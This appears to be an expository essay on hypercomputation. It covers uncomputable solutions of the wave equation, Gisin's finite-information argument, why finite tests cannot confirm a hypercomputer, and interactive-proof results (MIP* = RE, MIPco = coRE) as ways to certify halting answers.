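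*Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) mentions a suggestion to adopt the physical Church-Turing thesis as an axiom, much as physicists adopted the second law of thermodynamics after repeated failures to build perpetual motion machines. The success of computer simulations in physics supports the suggestion but cannot rule out exceptions in conditions nobody has studied.

### A wave with an uncomputable height

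The wave equation of classical physics may be an exception. Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, proved that a wave that starts from computable heights can become uncomputable.

Suppose a wave in three-dimensional space starts at rest, travels at speed 1, and has an initial height q(r) that depends only on the distance r from a centre. According to Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, the height at the centre at time t is

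q(t) + t·q′(t)

The slope q′ causes the difficulty, because a function can be computable while its slope is not. A simple construction shows this. For every program that halts, add a ripple to q. If the nth program halts after t steps, its ripple is

2^-n · 2^-t · sin(2^t (r − 1))

Programs that never halt add nothing. A Turing machine can compute q to within 2^-k by running the first k + 1 programs for k + 1 steps, because all the ripples it misses add up to less than 2^-k. But at r = 1, each ripple has height 0 and slope 2^-n, however late the program halts. The total slope there is therefore s, the number whose nth binary digit shows whether the nth program halts. At time 1, the height at the centre is q(1) + q′(1), which is exactly s. (To keep the wave smooth at the centre, one can fade out the ripples there without changing this result.)

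Nobody could produce this wave. If the radius is 1 metre, a program that halts after 36 steps already needs a ripple about as long as an atom is wide. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considered three ways to turn the theorem into a computer, even under very idealised assumptions about measurement:

- Start with the exact wave. This fails because measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties.
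- Start with waves whose heights match it more and more closely. This fails because the later waves need not approach the right result.
- Match the slopes as well as the heights. The results then approach the right one, but no program can supply the slopes.

In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) replied that the theorem depends on how a machine receives the initial wave. A machine that receives approximations of the slopes as well as the heights can compute the later heights. It can also compute the later wave on Sobolev spaces, which measure the difference between two waves by averaging squares over space, not by the largest difference in height.

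An instrument measures something closer to an average than to the height at a single point, and only a detector of zero size would read s. Suppose a detector at the centre averages the height over a ball of radius 0.01. For a wave that starts at rest, the integral of the squared height over all space never exceeds its initial value, so an error of δ in the initial heights changes the detector's reading by at most about 1,000δ. A digital computer can therefore calculate the reading to any accuracy from the initial heights alone.

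A general theorem explains the difference. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* states that a linear process of a broad type turns every computable input into a computable output if and only if there is a limit on how much it can enlarge an input. The wave equation has no such limit if size is measured by greatest height, because focusing can turn a low, steep ripple into a high one. In quantum mechanics, the total probability stays at 1, so the natural measure of size never grows. nLab's *computable physics* reports that Weihrauch and Zhong found Schrödinger's equation computable for this measure.

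The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky agreed that the initial wave was very unlikely to arise naturally, but he drew a weaker conclusion from the theorem, that physical laws do not have to preserve computability. This is true of the mathematical law, but it does not provide a usable device.

Boche and Pohl conclude that a digital computer generally cannot provide a trustworthy digital twin of a non-computable physical process. For the wave equation, this limit applies to the wave's height at an exact point, not to the reading of a detector with some width. They also write that a human can "certainly" solve a related problem by creative work, but their theorems concern only Turing machines and so do not establish this. If the original Church-Turing thesis is true, the human would have to do something other than follow rules.

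### Whether physical quantities have infinitely many digits

Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, argues that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Almost every real number contains an infinite amount, so he concludes that real numbers are not physically relevant, contrary to the assumption behind all exact machines.

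This would change where the digits in a chaotic system come from. Suppose a system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Each step moves the binary digits one place to the left, so after 50 steps the leading digit is the original 51st. In standard classical mechanics, that digit existed from the start, but in Gisin's alternative the initial number has only finitely many digits, and the system acquires new random bits over time, as *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics* (2020) explains. A machine that read s from such a quantity would give correct answers for a while and then random ones.

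Gisin describes his theory as empirically equivalent to classical mechanics, so no experiment within classical mechanics could show which is true. His case depends on the premise about information, which the Bekenstein bound supports. But the bound is itself a theoretical result that nobody has tested directly.

One could also object that infinitely many digits belong to our notation, not to the object. *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?* (2020) distinguishes a thing from its representation in this way. The diagonal of a square with sides of 1 metre has a length in metres of √2, a number with infinitely many digits, but its length is exactly 1 if we use the diagonal as the unit. This weakens the inference from infinitely many digits to infinite information. But the ratio of two unrelated lengths has the same digits in any units, and a machine would still have to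 read them.

Quantum mechanics poses a different problem for Gisin's view, because it describes even a single qubit with continuous amplitudes. But measuring a qubit gives only one bit. Estimating an amplitude requires measuring many identically prepared qubits, and each further binary digit takes about four times as many.

Even if Gisin is right, his argument does not rule out every hypercomputer. The black-hole computer uses ordinary bits rather than exact real numbers, though it needs unlimited time and memory.

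### Telling a hypercomputer from an ordinary computer

Suppose someone built a device and claimed that it decides the halting problem. Testers could ask it about 1,000 programs, but a Turing machine with a table of the 1,000 answers would respond identically. The same is true of any finite number of tests, so test results alone can never show that the device is a hypercomputer. Davis used this point against hypercomputation, and also objected that Siegelmann's networks only return what someone has put into their weights.

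The same point applies to experiments on randomness. An experiment records finitely many bits, and some program prints exactly those bits. Claims that experiments have shown quantum processes to be non-computable, which nLab mentions, therefore have to rely on quantum theory's account of where the bits came from.

The usual reply is that people always accept physical theories on finite evidence. No finite set of measurements proves that energy is conserved everywhere. Nor can tests show that a pocket calculator adds correctly in every case, because a faulty calculator could pass them all and go wrong later. We trust the calculator because we understand how it works. If a well-tested theory implied that a certain device decides the halting problem, engineers could have similar reasons to trust it.

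This reply is convincing against the claim that nobody could ever have evidence for a hypercomputer. Aaronson, in *Remarks on the Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, calls the physical thesis falsifiable, and in this broader sense it is. But the comparison with the calculator is not exact, because if we doubt a calculator's sum, we can work it out another way.

### Checking individual answers

We can check the device's "halts" output by running the program until it stops. If the device also gives the number of steps, we know how long the check will take, although it may be far too long. Running the program can only disprove a "never" output, not confirm it. Similarly, if an exact machine tests whether a number is zero, a digital computer can use approximations to confirm "not zero" but not "zero".

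A fraudulent device could run each program for a trillion steps and answer "never" if the program had not stopped by then. It would pass every test in which the testers checked its answers by running the programs for fewer steps. They could expose it with a program that counts to 10^100 and then stops, because they know that this program halts without having to run it. For every digital imitation, the diagonal argument gives a program that the imitation gets wrong or never answers. But the testers need the imitation's code to write that program, and no finite list of questions exposes every possible fraud.

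Testers could at least reduce the number of claims they have to trust by asking the device how many programs halt. If it reports that exactly 700 of 1,000 do, and 700 have already stopped, the 300 "never" answers all depend on a single claim, that no more than 700 halt. Running the programs for longer can't confirm this claim, but it would refute it if another program stopped.

The device could also supply proofs for an ordinary proof checker to confirm, but some true "never" answers would have to come without one.

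### Questioning two provers

A verifier can question two provers who cannot communicate, much as police question suspects separately, and sometimes check an answer without redoing the work. The verifier does not trust the provers, who may have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that if the provers share quantum entanglement, such a verifier can check any semidecidable claim. They called the result MIP* = RE, where MIP* is the class of problems that a verifier can check this way and RE is the class of semidecidable problems.

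The verifier turns the text of a program into a short game of questions and answers. If the program halts, the provers have strategies that win with probability as close to 1 as desired. If it never halts, no strategy wins with probability above 1/2, so cheating provers win 20 games in a row less than once in a million attempts. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program's text, not on how long the program runs.

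Entanglement lets the verifier control what the provers do. In a simple game, the verifier sends a random bit to each of two provers, and each returns a bit. The provers win if their answers differ when both received 1, and if their answers agree otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, and up to about 85% with it. A score close to 85% shows that they share entanglement and measure it in essentially one particular way.

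The proof uses tests of this kind to make the provers generate questions too long for the verifier to write out. This compresses a long game into a much shorter one. To check a program, the verifier runs it for a limited number of steps. If it has not stopped, the verifier plays a compressed version of the same game with a far higher limit, which contains a compressed game with a higher limit still, and so on. If the program halts, one of the levels detects it. If it never halts, each level requires more entanglement than the one before, and no finite amount is enough for the provers to win more than half the time.

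The provers may need an enormous amount of entanglement to prove that a program halts. No algorithm can calculate an upper limit on that amount for every program, because a computer could otherwise search all strategies within the limit and decide whether the program halts. MIP* = RE also covers only claims that a program halts, which we could already confirm by running the program.

Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proved a companion result for coRE, the class of problems for which a machine can confirm every "no" rather than every "yes". One such problem is whether a program never halts. Lin's provers also share a different kind of entanglement. Each prover in the 2020 result holds a separate part of a quantum system, whereas Lin's provers both act on one system, which may be infinite, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. For finite systems,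 the two descriptions allow the same results.

In theory, a verifier could use Lin's result to check that an AI agent never deletes a file, without trusting the provers. But ordinary quantum devices could not always serve as the provers. If finite systems could come close to a winning strategy for every program that never halts, a digital computer could search through larger and larger finite strategies and eventually confirm that each such program never halts, which is impossible. For some programs, the provers would therefore need an infinite system that no finite one can imitate closely enough, and nobody knows whether nature contains such systems.

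### What a certificate would rest on

If provers passed Lin's test, the certificate would depend on quantum theory, on the verifier's random questions and on the provers being unable to communicate. The verifier could enforce the last condition by placing the provers too far apart for a signal to travel between them in time.

Without such a test or a proof, a hypercomputer's answer of "never" would depend on a physical theory and on evidence that engineers had built the device as the theory requires. Ordinary computers also depend on physics, but a finite calculation needs the theory to hold only for finitely many steps and at limited precision, and anyone can repeat it on different hardware. A hypercomputer would need its theory to hold for infinitely many digits or an endless run, which is more than any experiment could test.

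The device's faults would also be hard to notice. In the black-hole design, if no signal arrives, the observer concludes that the program never halts, but a broken transmitter would also send no signal. If the program was searching for harmful behaviour by an AI system, this fault would make a dangerous system look safe.
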